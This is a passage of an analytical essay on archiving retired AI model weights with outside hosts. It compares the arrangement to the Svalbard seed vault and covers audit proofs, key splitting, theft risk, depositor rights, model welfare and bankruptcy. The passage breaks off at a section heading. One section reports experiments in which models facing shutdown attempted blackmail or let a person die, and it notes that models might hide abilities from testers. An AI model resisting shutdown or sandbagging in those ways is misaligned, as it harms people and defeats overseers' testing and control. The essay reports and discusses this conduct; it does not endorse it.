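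Tadi, Gopalachari and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts*, built a system of this kind and stored the root on a blockchain, where the host couldn't alter it. They deliberately changed 2,205 files across a series of full checks, and the system found all of them without a false alarm. When they checked samples of 300 files out of 1,000, with ten files damaged, they had a 97% chance of detecting the damage. Their largest collection was under half a gigabyte and everything ran on one machine, so the tests are better evidence for the logic of the method than for its speed on a very large model. A single retired model may not need a blockchain, since the developer could print the root in a newspaper instead.

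Sampling is poor at finding small losses. If the host had lost one of the 500 million blocks, a check of 459 blocks would have about a one in a million chance of finding the loss. Repeated checks help somewhat. A single check would find a loss of 0.1% about 37% of the time, while ten checks, each with fresh random blocks, would find it about 99% of the time.

Juels and Kaliski deal with small losses by making them repairable. The owner first adds an error-correcting code, which is spare data that a program can use to rebuild missing parts. The owner then encrypts the file and hides random check blocks, called sentinels, among the real ones, so that the host can't tell them apart. To test the host, the owner asks for the blocks at a few hundred sentinel positions. If the host has lost a fifth of the file, each sentinel has a one-in-five chance of being missing, so the host will almost certainly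 fail. If the host has damaged only three bits, it will probably pass, but the owner can repair them.

The spare data and sentinels typically make the file about 15% larger, so a 2-terabyte model would grow to about 2.3 terabytes. Ateniese and colleagues estimate that combining spot checks with error correction can reduce the chance of an undetected, unrepairable loss from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion. These estimates depend on a particular file layout and on the host not knowing which blocks the auditor will request.

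A host that promised three copies could keep only one and still pass every test by answering from the same disk. The owner can prevent this by encrypting each copy with a different key, so the host has to store three different files. A host could also pass every test and then refuse to return the file, as Juels and Kaliski acknowledge.

The tests also can't show whether anyone still has the key. A host could keep passing them for fifty years after the owner had lost it. Juels and Kaliski mention a scheme by Shah and colleagues in which an auditor checks that the storage company still has both the encrypted file and the decryption key. For a sealed deposit, the owner, rather than the host, could regularly prove that it still had the key without revealing it.

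### What if the developer registers a worthless file?

The proof-of-retention proposal would apply these methods to developers, so that outsiders could check a promise like Anthropic's to preserve its released models. The methods would also work for an outside host.

The main objection, which the proposal itself raises, is that a developer could register a file of zeros, delete the real model and publish perfect proofs forever. The developer wouldn't need to store the zeros, since a program could generate them whenever an auditor asked. Tadi and colleagues likewise exclude data that was already wrong when the owner registered it, because a fingerprint carries no information about a file's quality.

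Under the proposal, an outside auditor would confirm that the fingerprint belongs to a real model. Some auditors may already have access for safety testing and could do this without taking a copy. It would be easiest before the model is retired. At the developer's premises, the auditor could calculate the fingerprint of the weights, load the same file and run a few thousand prompts through it, then send those prompts to the public service and compare the results. The developer would then encrypt the file while the auditor watched, and the auditor would sign a statement giving the fingerprints of both the plain and encrypted versions.

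This check would catch a file of zeros or an older, cheaper model. A very similar version would be harder to detect, especially if the public service used rounded weights or added hidden instructions to each prompt. The auditor would have to ask the developer about those differences and test them too. The auditor would also have to be independent enough for the public to trust its findings, since nobody could check them afterwards.

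Under the proposal, an auditor could check the archived weights of a model already out of service against records of its old prompts and answers. The auditor would calculate how likely the weights are to produce those answers. The right model should, on average, give them a higher probability than a different model would. With enough old transcripts, this could be fairly convincing evidence, but the auditor would need to know the settings and hidden instructions in use at the time.

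### Splitting the key

An owner that keeps only one copy of the key could lose access to the whole deposit in an office fire, but each extra copy gives a thief another place to find it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a way to reduce both risks by splitting the key into pieces. A chosen number of pieces can rebuild the key, while any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

Shamir began with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock papers in a cabinet so that any six of them can open it together but no five can. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys, so Shamir used a curve instead.

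Suppose five people are to share a key, any three of them should be able to use it, and the key is the number 7. The owner chooses a random curve that starts at 7, such as:

q(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

It then gives each person one point on the curve. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the values are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Only one curve of this type passes through any three given points, so any three people can work out the curve and find the 7 at x = 0. For the first three people, the calculation is 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two people can draw a curve through their points from any starting value, so they can't tell which value is right. The real method uses much larger numbers and arithmetic on remainders, which ensures that two people learn nothing about the hidden number from their pieces.

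Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of losing their piece over the life of the deposit, independently of the others. The owner loses the key only if at least three of the five lose theirs. The chance of that is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

This is about 0.9%, against 10% with a single holder. If there is also a 10% chance that a thief gets any given piece, the main options are:

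| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance that a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| Five holders, each with the whole key | 0.001% | 41% |
| Five holders, any three needed | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Five holders, all five needed | 41% | 0.001% |

The 10% figures are illustrative, and the assumption of independence matters more. If all five holders work for the same company, one bankruptcy could scatter them. If they all use the same password manager, one flaw could expose every piece. Even a 2% chance of a disaster that affects all five would raise the risk of losing the key from 0.9% to about 2.8%. Spreading the pieces among different organisations would help, but the owner would then have to decide which ones to trust.

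Shamir's method also lets the owner replace the pieces without changing the key. The owner chooses a new curve that starts at the same number and hands out new points on it. A thief who had stolen two old pieces could not combine them with a new one. The key is vulnerable when three holders combine their pieces, because the machine that rebuilds it briefly holds the whole key. The holders should use a computer with no network connection and wipe it afterwards.

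### How many copies?

Extra copies of an unencrypted file involve the same trade-off as extra copies of a key. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of being lost over ten years and a 1% chance of being stolen. A second copy reduces the chance of losing the model from 5% to 0.25% but raises the chance of theft from 1% to about 2%. A third reduces the chance of loss to almost zero but raises the chance of theft to about 3%. If theft is as bad as loss, the owner should keep two copies.

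Encryption makes extra copies of the weights much safer, since a thief who steals one can't read it without the key. An owner could store encrypted copies on three continents and worry mainly about the key. The weights' survival would still depend on different organizations holding the copies, because a billing dispute with a single cloud company could lead to the loss of all three.

People who work on securing weights mostly worry about models in use. A model can answer questions only while its weights are in a chip's memory in usable form, usually on many networked machines. According to a RAND report on securing model weights, anyone who stole the weights would have an almost unrestrained ability to abuse the model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes what it might take to run a model while keeping its weights from the most capable governments. The design divides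 the system into separate parts and uses links whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction.

A vault that only stores an encrypted file needs much less than this, because it has no users, doesn't need the key, and can keep the disks disconnected between checks. The bigger risk is probably with the developer, where staff handle the unencrypted weights before sealing them and old copies may remain on forgotten servers. Sending a sealed copy to Norway doesn't reduce that risk. A developer that retires a model should delete its working copies and keep the key somewhere other than the vault.

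### Does it matter if someone steals an old model?

A thief usually wants a model for what it can do, and people can download models of similar ability for free a few months after its release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores each model by combining many benchmarks. In May 2026 it estimated that, since January, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Most companies keep a model in service longer than that.

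An open model has therefore often caught up by the time a closed one retires. The newest model that Anthropic retired in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025 and scores about 147 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores about 152. The margins of error overlap, so the two may be roughly equal. Either way, a thief would gain little general ability by stealing Sonnet 4.5 from a vault. People with bad intentions already have capable tools. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, its researchers used the open model GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

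The argument is weaker for particular skills. In October 2026, Epoch put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. Interconnects described the same model as more or less at the frontier on coding benchmarks, so the size of the gap depends heavily on what the tests measure. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the overall gap had widened slightly since October 2025, so it would be unwise to assume that open models will keep getting closer.

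A single model can also be much further ahead than the average. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If a company withdrew such a model early because it was too dangerous, the weights might be well ahead of any open model a thief could download instead. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model when it came out, but CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged it "still significantly less capable" on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

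Stolen weights can also be useful in ways that benchmarks don't measure. A competitor might learn how the developer builds its models. An attacker could use an old model to look for tricks that also work on its successor, without the developer noticing. The weights may contain private text memorised from the training data, which remains sensitive even after a better model comes out. The developer might also store versions that it never released, including one without the safety training.

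Stolen copies can't be recalled, but for most models a theft probably becomes less harmful as the model ages. The weights' value to historians is more likely to grow. A developer could therefore start with a few sealed copies and strict rules for using the key, then allow more copies and loosen the rules once open models had clearly overtaken the old one in the skills that worried the developer.

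## Whom does the owner's sole right of withdrawal protect?

The rule that only the depositor may take a box back mainly protects the depositor. At Svalbard it does little harm to anyone else, because the depositing gene bank has to keep offering the same seeds from its own collection. A company that deposited a retired AI model under the same rule would protect its secrets and its freedom to change its mind. Researchers, users and perhaps the model itself would benefit much less.

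### The argument for depositor control

The case for the rule has three premises:

1. The owner wants the material to survive.
2. The owner is the best judge of how anyone should use it.
3. Institutions will deposit material only if they keep control of it.

If all three premises are true, a host should release a deposit only to its owner or on the owner's instructions. The premise about willingness to deposit could almost be enough on its own. If owners would not deposit without the rule, a host might accept it even for an owner it thought careless, since a sealed copy is better than none.

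Gene banks exist to keep seeds alive, but some have done it badly. ETC Group's *Svalbard’s Doomsday Vault* (2008), a briefing by an organisation that campaigns for small farmers, recalls that in the 1980s Canada's national gene bank left seeds in boxes in office corridors, where a television crew filmed mice among the grain. A gene bank outside Bangkok kept more beer than seeds in its cold storage. In Cameroon, a weekend power failure destroyed the collection of roots and tubers. A frozen spare copy abroad protects well against such failures, at least for crops that survive freezing.

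A gene bank may not be the best judge of how people should use its seeds. It has the catalogue and knows its treaty obligations, but the farmers who grew a variety for generations may know far more about what it is good for. This matters little at Svalbard, because breeders can request the same seeds from the gene bank's own stock.

There is strong evidence that gene banks insist on control. Governments had refused for years to send samples abroad before Norway offered to store them without acquiring any rights. ETC Group was critical of gene banks in general, but it thought Svalbard "a pretty good bet", partly because people expected Norway to treat the boxes as "the sovereign property of those who deposit them".

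AI developers fit the premises less well. Storing a retired model costs them little and Anthropic has promised to do it, so for now they probably want the weights to survive. But a company can also have reasons to want an old model gone, such as its value as evidence in a lawsuit, and a gene bank rarely has such a reason to want its barley gone. In 2025, for example, parents in California sued OpenAI, claiming that GPT-4o had encouraged their son's suicide. A court can order a company to preserve evidence once a dispute has begun, but that doesn't help people who discover a harm years later.

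A developer knows more than anyone about the dangerous things its model can do, and so about who could safely have a copy. But it is badly placed to decide whether outsiders should examine the model for faults, because their findings could cost it money.

Developers would almost certainly refuse a host that could open the file, but they might not use a host that lacked access either. Many gene banks deposited seeds at Svalbard because it offered a safe, free freezer that they could not have built themselves. A large AI company can rent storage on three continents and keep every key. The main thing it can't provide for itself is credibility with people who doubt its promises, and a deposit that it can withdraw at will would do little to persuade them.

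Owners sometimes hand things over without keeping control. The law requires British publishers to give the British Library a copy of every book they print, and the library decides who may read it. So the premise that owners insist on control applies only to voluntary deposits, and a government that wanted copies of retired models would not have to let the owners keep control of them.

### GRAIN's objection

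GRAIN, a Barcelona-based organisation that supports small farmers, published a criticism of the Svalbard seed vault, "Faults in the vault", on the day it opened in 2008. GRAIN argued that farmers had bred the world's crops and that scientists had then collected the seeds without asking the farmers whether they agreed to the terms. The seeds went into gene banks, which became the vault's depositors. Since only a depositor may withdraw a box, the farmers had almost no direct access to the copies. The international crop centres in the CGIAR network held their seeds in trust for the world, but farmers had no part in running the trust.

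GRAIN called the vault "mostly the CGIAR's private stash". Of the first 19 depositors, only three were national gene banks from developing countries. GRAIN also feared that the ban on duplicates would keep other countries out. If a CGIAR centre had already deposited a country's traditional beans, Norway could refuse the country's own samples. The country could normally get the beans elsewhere, but if a disaster left only the Svalbard copy, the country would need the CGIAR's permission to get them.

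That fear was partly mistaken. National gene banks and universities now own about 40% of the samples, and NordGen can't reliably tell when two gene banks have sent the same variety, so it would struggle to turn a country away for sending a duplicate. However, the international centres still own more than half, and non-governmental organisations own less than 1%. GRAIN's point about farmers still holds, because a national gene bank is an institution too.

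Cary Fowler, who then ran the Crop Trust, said that such criticism "seriously misrepresents" the vault. In an interview in Common Dreams' *NGOs Wary of Doomsday Seed Vault* (2008), he pointed out that non-profit seed savers were already using it and corporations were not. He added that the Crop Trust regarded gene banks and farmers' fields as complementary. Both points were fair, but farmers still had no say over a box that someone else had deposited.

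Jan Borring, a senior adviser at Norway's environment ministry, answered GRAIN on Norway's behalf in a response dated 2 May 2008, and GRAIN replied two weeks later. Norway did not change the rule after this exchange, and kept it when it revised the contract in 2013. According to ETC Group, Norway pledged an amount equal to 0.1% of spending on commercial seed to support farmers' rights on the day before the opening, and challenged other governments to do the same. The money could help farmers save seed at home, but it gave them no rights in the vault.

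Some readers thought GRAIN was alleging a conspiracy between the vault and the big seed companies, so it clarified that its concern was more general. It said that a few companies dominated plant breeding and used patents to control seeds, so it mattered who controlled any gene bank's material, even if everyone involved was honourable. This is a better argument than the one about a private stash because it doesn't require anyone at Svalbard to behave badly.

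Much of the wider quarrel was about whether to freeze seeds at all. Vanaja Ramprasad of the GREEN Foundation, which supports community seed banks in India, told Inter Press Service (republished by Common Dreams) that frozen seeds do not evolve as growing conditions change. ICRISAT, the international crop institute in India, pointed out that it had used its own gene bank to restore sorghum that Ethiopia and Rwanda lost during civil wars. Crop Trust (2015) later called the choice between fields and freezers a false dichotomy. ETC Group largely agreed, but it wanted the freezers to serve as a backup for farmers and thought governments had reversed those roles.

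Collectors and governments had taken the seeds from the farmers before the withdrawal rule applied, when they set the terms for the samples without involving the farmers. Norway accepted everyone's existing rights, so it preserved that imbalance. This matters most to farmers who no longer grow the variety themselves. Breen (2015), in *Saving seeds*, reports from an interview with Fowler that most of the samples at Svalbard can no longer be found in the field.

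### When the growers hold the box

Breen, a political scientist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, also interviewed Native American seed savers in 2013 and found little support for gene banks. "Money opens black boxes," said Clayton Brascoupé, who directed an association of traditional Native American farmers. He and others expected seed companies to get whatever they wanted from public collections, regardless of the contracts. Louie Hena, an elder of Tesuque Pueblo in New Mexico, objected to the storage itself, whatever the contract terms. He regarded seeds as living beings with ties to the soil and to the people who plant and eat them, and thought it wrong to isolate them in liquid nitrogen.

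Breen nevertheless thought that Svalbard might win over some of these critics, because it does no breeding research, has no ties to seed companies and lets only the depositor open a box. She suggested that storage in cold rock might be less objectionable than storage in liquid nitrogen because it resembles a traditional seed cache. One obstacle was that, as she understood the rules, a depositor needed authorisation from its national government, and many of the people she spoke to trusted the American government less than anyone else.

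One project Breen studied was the Cherokee Nation's seed garden in Oklahoma. The tribe gave seeds to any registered member who wanted them, and some Cherokee worried that companies would get them that way. A group of elders was working on a policy to control access. In 2019, after National Public Radio interviewed Pat Gwin about the seed programme, the Crop Trust's director of science invited the tribe to use the vault. The next year the tribe sent nine samples of corn, beans and squash, including the White Eagle corn it uses in ceremonies. In Anadisgoi's *Cherokee Nation first tribe in U.S. to send heirloom seeds*, an article from the tribe's own news service, Gwin said it was valuable to know that the seeds would be "forever protected and available to us, and us only".

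For Gwin, exclusive control was a large part of the attraction. That control fits awkwardly with Svalbard's usual condition that the same seeds should be available elsewhere, since the tribe's programme serves its own citizens. The condition is subject to national law, however, and Norway can waive it. The Cherokee deposit resembles a company's secret model more than most of the vault's barley does. The difference is that the people guarding the corn are descended from those who bred it, and they have good historical reasons to fear that outsiders will take it.

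Peru's Potato Park is another case in which growers made the deposit. Six Quechua communities near Cusco manage its roughly 9,000 hectares under their customary laws, according to IIED's *Quechua farmers take their potato seeds to Svalbard* (2017). In 2015 their representatives took potato seed to the vault. The communities had produced the seed themselves with help from the International Potato Center in Lima, according to *Potatoes in the Arctic* (2015). Crop Trust's *Andean potato varieties once lost now safeguarded forever* gives the quantity as 750 seeds, but it may mean 750 samples, since 750 seeds would fill only one and a half ordinary packets. PotatoPro's *Peru to send 1500 native potato varieties to arctic seed vault* had earlier announced a plan to send more than 1,500 varieties.

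Farmers normally plant potatoes as tubers, which grow into copies of the parent plant. A true potato seed, from the plant's small green fruit, is a new genetic mixture. The deposit therefore keeps the genes of the park's potatoes safe but would not bring back each variety exactly as the farmers know it, so they still need to plant tubers.

The communities had reason to want their own names on the boxes. ANDES, the Peruvian association that works with them, explains in *Potato Park* that outsiders had sometimes used samples from traditional crops to obtain private rights over the varieties or new ones bred from them. The communities wanted exchange in both directions. Under an agreement signed in 2004, the International Potato Center returned more than 400 native varieties to the park, and according to ANDES the centre gained about 200 varieties for its collection. The farmers got their potatoes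 back by negotiating with the centre. Svalbard's rules would not have helped them, because the vault takes instructions only from depositors.

These two deposits show that growers can resolve GRAIN's complaint within the existing rules by becoming the depositor. But few have done so. The Counter's *Cherokee Nation to deposit crucial crop varieties in Norwegian seed bank*, citing the Guardian, described the Cherokee seeds as only the second deposit from an Indigenous community, twelve years after the vault opened. If a national gene bank signs for a community, the community has to ask the gene bank for its seeds. And some Indigenous growers still reject the idea of depositing entirely. Forge Project, a Native-led arts organisation in New York, published an article about growers who keep seeds by planting and sharing them. It describes institutional seed banks, including Svalbard, as reflecting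 "a colonial approach to preservation".

*The ethics of the Svalbard global seed vault* (2011) reports critics' fear that large corporations could exploit the collections that small seed banks send to Norway. The vault is an unlikely route because a corporation can't withdraw another institution's box. But that restriction covers only the spare copy, and a corporation could much more easily request the same seeds from the small bank's home collection, which the vault's rules normally require the bank to keep open.

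### An open collection and a private file

If the Svalbard vault were destroyed, breeders could still get the same barley from the gene bank that deposited it. A biologist who wants to repeat an experiment on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has retired, can't get a copy of the weights. If Anthropic deposited a sealed copy in Norway, it would guard against the loss of the weights, but she would be no better or worse off, because the retirement had already ended her access.

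For a model with open weights, such as Llama 3.1, a sealed deposit would work much as it does for seeds, because anyone can download another copy. A closed model that is still in service is a halfway case, because people can put questions to it but can't study its weights. They usually lose even that access when the company retires the model, though paying subscribers could still use Claude Opus 3 after its retirement.

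A host that copied Svalbard's conditions would accept a model only if the developer kept it available in some form, and few retired closed models would qualify. Without that condition, the host would be closer to a bank's strongroom. That could still be worthwhile, because a company might be willing in 2060 to release a model that it would never release now, and it can't do so if it has lost the weights. But the public would benefit only if the owner chose to release them.

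GRAIN's question about who made the material also applies to weights. The developer paid for the training, but the model learned from text produced by millions of writers and programmers, who were often not asked for permission. They have less at stake in the stored file than a farmer has in the stored seeds of a variety that has vanished from the fields, because a novelist whose book went into the training data still has the book. A deposit on Svalbard's terms would not affect any claim she might have against the developer, just as Norway's contract does not affect disputes over seeds.

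### When the developer changes its mind

A sealed copy with an outside host protects a developer well against accidents and ransomware. If an employee deletes the wrong directory or a criminal locks the company's servers, the developer can ask the host for the copy and carry on.

The owner's sole right of withdrawal does little to protect a deposited model from its own developer. Suppose a company deposits a model in 2027 and promises to keep it for historians. Four years later, new managers decide that the old model is a legal risk. Under Svalbard's rules, they could ask for it back or tell the host to dispose of it without giving a reason. If the file was encrypted, they could make it unreadable by destroying the keys, without contacting the host.

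The host could make a withdrawal embarrassing by publishing a register of its contents, as NordGen does, because journalists would see that the model was gone and could ask why. But destroying the keys would not change the register, and the host would keep storing a file that nobody could ever read.

Companies change their minds about old models. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users protested, then announced its retirement again within six months. Those decisions were about access, and OpenAI may well have kept the weights throughout, but a promise to store a model depends on the same managers and budget.

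A black-box deposit lets the owner take everything back. That suits a gene bank, whose customers can get the seeds elsewhere, but it is a weakness for a developer that wants people to believe its promise. The deposit is like a bank account in which a mother saves for her son under her own name, because she can spend the money whenever she likes. If she put the money into a trust that she couldn't revoke, the trustee would have to refuse to give it back.

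### Does keeping the weights help the model?

A sealed deposit addresses some of Anthropic's reasons for worrying about retiring models better than others. It does least for users who are attached to an old model, because they want to talk to it and can't while it is in storage. Researchers would have to wait until the owner withdrew it. Storage alone might help with the other two reasons, which are the models' apparent aversion to shutdown and their possible moral status.

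The aversion has appeared in tests. Haggstrom describes Anthropic's experiments with leading models in simulated workplaces, where some models that expected to be shut down tried blackmail and some were willing to let a person die. A model that expected the company to keep its weights might have less reason to resist shutdown. Haggstrom rejects this reasoning, arguing that a company that has to choose its policies to avoid provoking a dangerous AI should never have built and released it. He is probably right about what the company should have done, but a company that already has such a model still needs a policy for retiring it, and storing the weights costs little.

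Haggstrom takes the moral question more seriously. Philosophers call a being a moral patient if its interests matter for its own sake, as a dog's do. Nobody knows whether any AI system is a moral patient, and he thinks this uncertainty justifies some precaution.

But keeping the weights may not be the right precaution. *Model weight preservation*, an essay in the newsletter Meditations on Digital Minds, assumes for the sake of argument that there is a moral patient connected with a model like Claude. The essayist welcomes Anthropic's commitment but doubts that storage would help the patient survive. That depends on what sort of thing the patient is, and the essayist borrows a set of candidates from the philosopher David Chalmers.

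The patient might be the abstract pattern of numbers that makes up the model. If that pattern exists the way the number 2 does, nobody can destroy it and there is no point in preserving it. If it exists only while a physical copy does, storage keeps it in existence, but the essayist doubts that this is the kind of survival anyone should care about. If a laboratory promised to keep your DNA and use it after your death to create people with happy lives, you wouldn't expect to wake up as one of them, and their happiness wouldn't make up for anything you had suffered.

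The obvious reply is that DNA doesn't contain a person's character or memories, whereas weights contain nearly all of a model's psychology. The essayist answers with another thought experiment, in which a distant galaxy happens to contain an exact double of you, with the same mind as well as the same DNA. If you died and your double lived on, you would not have survived.

This shows that resemblance isn't enough, but a restored model would also come from the same file that ran before, whereas your double has no connection with you. The essayist describes this kind of connection with the term "continuant", meaning anything that a being causes to share most of its psychology. If an engineer copies a machine's weights to an archive disk, the copy on the disk is a continuant of the copy on the machine, so on this view storage might preserve a patient after all.

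But a company runs a popular model on many machines at once. Copies on two machines may both come from the same master file, but neither caused the other. An archive copy would continue only the line it came from. One could connect all the copies by tracing each back to the master and then forward again. The essayist gives this argument some weight but finds such zigzag chains contrived. It is hard to say whether the essayist is right, because people have never had to decide whether they survive in a copy of a copy.

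The patient might instead be a particular machine running the model. Storing the weights elsewhere won't stop the company from reusing that machine for its next model. To save every such patient, the company would have to keep all the hardware. The essayist asked three chatbots what this would cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They estimated that storing one copy of the weights would cost under $100 a year, and that keeping all the hardware would cost between a million and a hundred million times as much, or up to $10 billion a year. Chatbots' guesses are poor evidence, but even if they overstated the gap a thousandfold, keeping the hardware would still cost at least a thousand times as much as storing the weights.

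The patient might instead be a single conversation, which can pass between several machines before it ends. The weights don't include the conversation, so storing them would preserve very little of what was specific to it. Some models' statements fit this view. The essay quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which mentions occasional sadness about conversations ending and "a sense that the conversational instance dies".

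A being can have interests besides survival. If a model wants its weights kept, keeping them might be good for it, as getting what she wants may be good for a person. A developer could train its models to want this, but the essayist points out that it could as easily train them to want 2 + 2 to equal 4, which would satisfy them without the developer doing anything more. When the essayist asked, instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 said they would prefer modified weights to exact preservation. Models' answers to such questions vary with the wording, and a company could keep the original and modify a copy.

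The essayist tentatively suggests three ways to make preservation more useful. The company could keep the original machine as well as the file. It could begin or end every conversation on one machine that it planned to keep, so that all the conversations had a part in common. It could also encourage models to identify with something that will last. The last suggestion draws on the philosopher Mark Johnston, who holds that what counts as a person's survival depends partly on what that person identifies with.

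An outside host would be badly suited to the suggestion about the original machine. The host keeps a file safe for decades by copying it to new disks and throwing the old ones away. If the original hardware mattered, this routine maintenance would destroy it.

These doubts also weaken the safety argument. A capable model could reason the same way and conclude that a stored file has nothing to do with its own survival, in which case the promise would not reassure it. The essayist warns against manipulating models into believing otherwise, since a clever one might notice and come to regard the company as an enemy.

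The remaining benefit is the precedent, which the essayist considers the main one. A company that keeps a small promise to its models now may find it easier to make bargains with more capable ones later, and gets into the habit of avoiding irreversible acts. This seems a better reason for keeping weights than any theory of what a model is, but it doesn't favour a black-box deposit in particular. The model would not be a party to the contract, so it couldn't ask for the file's release or object to its destruction, and the company could still break its promise.

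### The case for leaving the developer in charge

The strongest reason to let a developer keep exclusive control is that it may need to destroy a model. Haggstrom has little faith in the tests companies run before release. A capable model might hide its abilities from testers, and since GPT-4 came out in 2023, people have kept discovering new abilities in models months after their release. A company could therefore release a dangerous model in good faith and learn of the danger only later. He illustrates the need to be able to destroy such a model by suggesting that data centres should have petrol in their sprinklers. If an outsider had a right to keep a copy, the developer could never be sure it had destroyed the last one.

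*Model weight preservation* finds this fairly convincing. It adds that people would be more likely to believe a promise with exceptions for safety than an absolute one, since hardly anyone would expect a company to keep an obviously dangerous file for ever. A reader of Haggstrom's post proposed a compromise in which researchers would study the dangerous model at a guarded site with no network connection and delete it permanently on a fixed date. They might learn how the danger arose, but somebody could steal the weights before then.

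Secrecy also has legitimate purposes. Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its safeguards, and a competitor can study how the developer built it. Secrecy might also protect the model itself. If it were a moral patient, publishing its weights would let anyone run it cruelly, and nobody could supervise thousands of private copies.

Encryption would partly address Brascoupé's warning about money. A seed company might bribe someone at a gene bank to open a packet, but a host that stores encrypted weights without the key has nothing readable to sell, so a briber would have to target someone who works for the developer.

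The power to delete, however, protects the public only if the developer is willing to use it. A model that is unusually good at breaking into computers is dangerous but also valuable, so the developer may prefer to keep it. Under black-box rules, the host would have no right to destroy the file, even if it learned from news reports what the model could do.

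## What happens to stored weights when the developer disappears?

If a developer deposited its weights on Svalbard's terms and then failed, whoever took over its property could collect them. The new owner might be a rival or a lender with no interest in keeping the model. If nobody took over, the host could keep storing the weights for decades, but no one could read them unless the decryption key had survived.

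### What a developer owns

The law has not settled how anyone can own weights, which are numbers rather than physical objects, so a court might not be able to order their return as it could with a gene bank's barley.

Copyright covers most software, but in the United States it requires a human author. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin, copyright probably doesn't protect weights because a training process produces them, not a person. By mid-2026 no American court had ruled directly that it did. A developer could argue that its engineers are authors because they chose the data and the settings, but they did not choose the individual numbers. The developer probably can't patent the weights either, because American law doesn't allow patents on bare numbers. Copyright is more likely to protect the code that runs the model, since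 programmers wrote it.

The European Union also has a special right for databases that were expensive to assemble. The French law firm Dreyfus (2026) concludes that a trained model is not a database in this sense. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* is less certain. A protected database needs a systematic arrangement that lets people retrieve individual items. Anyone can search a weights file for a particular number, but the number will mean nothing to them. However, the EU's Court of Justice has accepted that a topographical map can be a database, so it may interpret the requirement broadly.

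Both law firms regard trade secrecy as the main protection. In American law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Encryption is one such step, so a sealed deposit should strengthen a developer's claim. The protection doesn't stop a competitor from independently training a similar model, and it ends if the weights become public.

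Contracts cover some of the gaps, but they bind only the people who agreed to them. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls contract drafting "the last real line of defence". In practice, "title" to deposited weights means the rights in the secret and the right to make the host return the file, plus ownership of the disk if the developer supplied one.

The type of legal right protecting the weights still matters after the developer has gone. A trade secret has no expiry date, so the public never gains a right to see it. Copyright does expire, but in the United States it can last 120 years for a company's work, and archivists are often afraid to copy an old program when they can't find its owner. If copyright doesn't cover weights, a historian who lawfully obtained an old model wouldn't need to find a copyright owner to copy its weights, but would still have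 that problem with the code in the same package.

### One developer and four endings

Suppose a Delaware company called Alder retires a model in 2027. It encrypts the weights and deposits them with a Norwegian host that has copied the seed vault's contract. Alder keeps the only key. The host pays for storage however Alder ends, as Norway does for seeds. The other answers vary:

| How Alder ends | Who has title | Who can demand the file | Who has the key |
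|---|---|---|---|
| Another company buys it | Alder, or the buyer after a merger | The buyer's managers | Probably the buyer |
| A bankruptcy court approves a sale of its assets | The buyer of the weights | The buyer, as successor in title | The buyer, if the seller can find it |
| Nobody buys the weights and the trustee abandons them | Alder, now an empty shell | Anyone who can still act for Alder | Perhaps nobody |
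| It dissolves and forgets the deposit | Unclear until a court decides | A receiver, if a court appoints one | Perhaps nobody |

A purchase of Alder's shares would change the least. Alder would still exist and remain the depositor, so the host might never hear about the sale. If Alder merged into the buyer instead, the combined company would receive all of Alder's property under Delaware law and become its successor in title. In both cases the buyer's managers could withdraw or destroy the weights.

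The key is most likely to survive when another company buys the developer, because the staff and computers usually come with it. But some large technology companies instead hire an AI company's people and license its technology, as Google did with Character.AI in 2024. A deposit made by such a company would stay with the business while the people who knew about it left.

### When a court approves a sale

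An American company that can't pay its debts usually files for bankruptcy under Chapter 11 or Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code. Under Chapter 11, the company normally keeps operating while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. Under Chapter 7, a trustee takes over and sells its assets.

Section 541 of the Code puts the company's property into an "estate", wherever the property is and whoever holds it. Alder's rights in a file in Norway would be part of the estate. Section 542 requires people who hold such property to hand it over, though the trustee might need a Norwegian court to enforce this against the host.

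Section 363 then allows a sale of the assets after notice and a hearing, often free of other people's claims. A lender with security over the weights can bid the debt Alder owes it instead of cash. So the weights could go to a lender that wants to resell them quickly, or to a competitor that wants to study the model and then delete it.

The host would have to hand over the deposit to either of them. The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's contract recognises a successor in title regardless of its intentions, so the buyer would not have to explain why it wanted the file. A court's sale order would also be better proof of succession than many gene banks could produce, so the host would have little excuse for delay.

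Buyers have paid to have an asset destroyed. When the online toy shop Toysmart collapsed in 2000, it tried to sell the customer list it had promised never to share, and the Federal Trade Commission sued. A subsidiary of Disney, which owned most of Toysmart, paid $50,000 for the shop to destroy the list. That was good for the customers, but a competitor could make the same kind of offer for an old model, and a trustee whose job was to raise money for creditors would have to take it seriously.

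Alder could not easily prevent this with a clause giving the weights to a museum if Alder went bankrupt. Section 363 lets a sale go ahead despite terms that take away a company's property because it has become insolvent. A gift that Alder had completed years earlier, while it could still pay its debts, would be much more likely to hold up.

### When nobody wants the weights

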